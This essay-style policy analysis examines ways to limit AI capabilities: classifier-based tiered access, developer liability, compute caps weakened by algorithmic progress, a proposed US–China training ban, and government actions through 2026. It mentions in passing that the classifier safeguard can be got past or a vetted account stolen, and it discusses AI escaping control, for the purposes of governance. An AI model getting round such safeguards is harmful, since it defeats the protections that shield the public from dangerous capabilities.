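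People who have not been vetted still have some of their biology questions answered by a weaker model. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a classifier, a program that sorts requests, can decline a biology question on the public model and pass it to Opus 5, which knows less biology. An update in August 2026 cut this rerouting by about 85%, and most users whose questions are no longer rerouted presumably get better answers. The figure doesn't show whether any of those questions were dangerous.

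This kind of tiered access leaves the full ability in the public model, behind safeguards, so it is not a limit by design. Anyone who gets past the classifier or steals a vetted user's account can use that ability. A developer could avoid the first problem by training a separate public model on filtered data, but would have to pay for another very expensive training run.

Competitors can also undermine restricted access. Anthropic reserved its model's hacking ability for a few organisations, but months later Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which let anyone download roughly the same ability without vetting. Restricting access gave defenders a head start, which is valuable if they use the time to find and fix flaws.

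### When a rival drops the limit

The decision rule compared a limit's benefits with its costs to everyone. A company is more likely to compare its own gains and losses. If it expects to pay for a share λ of the harm its system causes, a limit is profitable only when

λ · (expected harm removed) > profit lost.

In the earlier example, a limit removed 164 units of expected harm a year at a cost of 100. A company that bore that whole cost would impose the limit only if it expected to pay for at least 61% of the harm.

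Competition makes the company's position worse, because it can lose a whole sale when a customer finds the limited product only slightly less useful. The customer then uses a rival's unrestricted system, so the danger remains. If half the customers left, and every customer accounted for an equal share of the harm and the cost, the limit's net benefit to society would fall from 64 to 32.

Countries face much the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

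### Making developers pay for harm

Governments could raise λ through liability. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes, in "How to not build AGI", strict, joint and several liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible.

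Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive, small or demonstrably controllable, which would give them a financial reason to limit their systems by design. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a passive system as one that can do very little without direct human control, "even under modest modification". Many leading chatbots would probably fail this test, since a short script can turn them into agents.

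In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, conceded that liability is a poor answer to extreme harms. If someone used a company's model to start a pandemic, the damage could far exceed everything the company owned. In the earlier example, where the harm had a severity of 1,000, a company with assets of 500 could pay for at most half of it. The limit would then save the company at most 82 a year, still less than the 100 the limit costs. Aguirre's proposal partly answers this objection, because it includes criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases and lets courts stop dangerous work before any harm occurs.

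### Caps on computing power

Aguirre wants governments to cap computing power, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP in total for training and running a system, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second while it runs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. He chose computing power because regulators can count it and only a few companies make the chips, whereas anyone can copy software almost for free.

To help enforce the caps, manufacturers could build chips that connect only with approved chips, or that stop working without regular permission from a regulator. Aguirre would require such permission for any tightly connected cluster that can perform more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A cluster at that speed would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so smaller clusters are unlikely to exceed the cap for now.

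He also tries to close some obvious loopholes. If a company uses a large model to produce training material for a small one (distillation), the computing power used for the large model would count towards the small one's total. After negotiations between countries, an international agency would oversee the caps and could raise or lower them.

However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Aguirre accepts that a cap might not prevent a harmful AGI unless it were quite low, which is why he also wants liability and licensing. A cap on total computing power also applies regardless of what the developer uses it for. A company would face the same limit whether it used 10²⁶ FLOP on a weather model or on an agent that finds flaws in banking software.

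### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

Better algorithms and training data reduce the computing power that a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a fixed cap allows as much ability as a cap

rᵗ

times higher would have allowed at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about three, at which a model that took 10,000 leading chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. After three years, a fixed cap would admit 3³, or 27, times as much effective computing power.

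More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of around 10×, but its estimates ranged from 2× to 400×, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its higher figure by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability, while taking the median instead gives about 16×.

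| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Effective size of a fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 8 times |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3-fold | 27 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1,000 times |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 125,000 times |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 216,000 times |

By Epoch AI's best guess, regulators would have to lower Aguirre's cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP within three years to keep the same abilities out of reach. A cluster that would have needed 32 years to train a model at the original cap could by then train an equally capable one in about 12 days, so regulators would also have to monitor much smaller clusters.

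A cap might slow this progress, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more as models get larger. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's comparisons, in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Developers who could not keep scaling up would miss some of these gains.

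That evidence comes from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, far less than it takes to train any leading model. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in the computing power used to train them, probably because of better data. So a cap would probably slow the progress that makes the cap less effective, but not stop that progress.

### An agreement between rivals

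Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose stopping the progress itself through an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be explicitly exempt.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In practice they can perform roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about three years to perform 10²⁴. If the computation needed to train an equally able model kept falling tenfold a year, the same chips could train one in about four months after a year of progress. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more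 capable or monitoring harder. Governments would check on each other through inspections, intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, and could respond to violations with sanctions or stronger measures.

This deals with competition more directly than any company's promise, but it requires a great deal of governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful abilities and the United States' lead, and would risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give states powers they could abuse, although Scher and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to keep the thresholds useful without them. They say neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

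The case for acting early is that some opportunities may not return. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, sorts the ways governments could lose control by how easily they could reverse them. For example, governments could repair a lack of enforcement but could not make people unlearn a better algorithm. Controlling a dangerous model also becomes much harder once someone has trained it, because a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a country could never prove that it had deleted every copy.

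Barnett concludes that governments should prepare now, while most AI chips are still in relatively few large data centres. Tracking chips would cost much less than a halt and would also help with milder policies. But even tracking might be difficult, because governments would have to convince rivals that their military sites contained no hidden chips.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed the political strategist Steve Bannon among the unusually varied signatories.

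*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's own poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. Only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but that figure seems to include everyone outside the 5%, some of whom may have been unsure.

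Ball mainly objected in the debate that a law would have to define superintelligence and would probably ban useful systems by mistake. He expected that by about 2030 an AI might have largely solved mathematics and greatly sped up science without threatening anyone. He also pointed out that researchers cannot judge whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. If only an approved group could do that work, it would have a monopoly on a very powerful technology.

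Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could require AI companies to show a regulator that their systems would not help terrorists or escape control, just as drug companies have to show that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms. Ball doubted that this would work for general systems. He said that aviation regulators approve a plane largely by checking many separate parts against known standards, and that nobody has such standards for an AI system that can do almost anything. He also expected established industries to use the regulator to block competition, for instance by demanding proof that a model would not eliminate jobs.

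Both arguments give developers some reason to prefer limits. If a company had to prove that its system was safe, it could do so much more easily for a program that only predicts protein structures than for a general agent. A licensing law could therefore encourage narrow systems without requiring them. The statement sets a goal but doesn't say how governments would enforce it.

### What governments had done by late 2026

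By late 2026, no major government had adopted a cap like Aguirre's or an agreement like MIRI's. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as one test for which models face extra duties, but it allows developers to exceed that amount.

The United States has mostly tried to control who can use a finished model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. That month Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a government order that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government then let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a few defenders and infrastructure companies. At the government's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to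 approved customers, but said this should not become the long-term default.

The episode showed that a government can get a model withdrawn within days, but also how competition undermines such a measure. According to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the order took a useful product away from customers and did little to reduce the danger.

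### Limits that pay for themselves

Some limits don't have to be required by law because customers want them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists worries about reliability and security among the leading obstacles to using agents, so a company that can ease those worries may sell more. The IBM developers' fixed workflows and narrow permissions are good examples of such limits. Spending limits, steps that users can undo and complete records of what an agent did are probably examples too. Google's move to Rust was similar because the safer language also saved its programmers time.

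A few other limits burden developers so little that they should mostly survive competition. The Singapore Consensus suggests that developers share filters for removing material such as weapons instructions from training data, because the filters are easy to share and no developer gains from having that material. The second reason seems right for detailed weapons instructions, but less so for related material on ordinary biology and programming.

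Customers have much less reason to pay for limits that mainly protect other people. A bank will pay extra for an agent that cannot send money to strangers, because the bank would bear the loss. It gains almost nothing from an agent that cannot help someone make a pathogen, so a developer that leaves that knowledge out must either absorb the cost or persuade a government to impose the same limit on its competitors.
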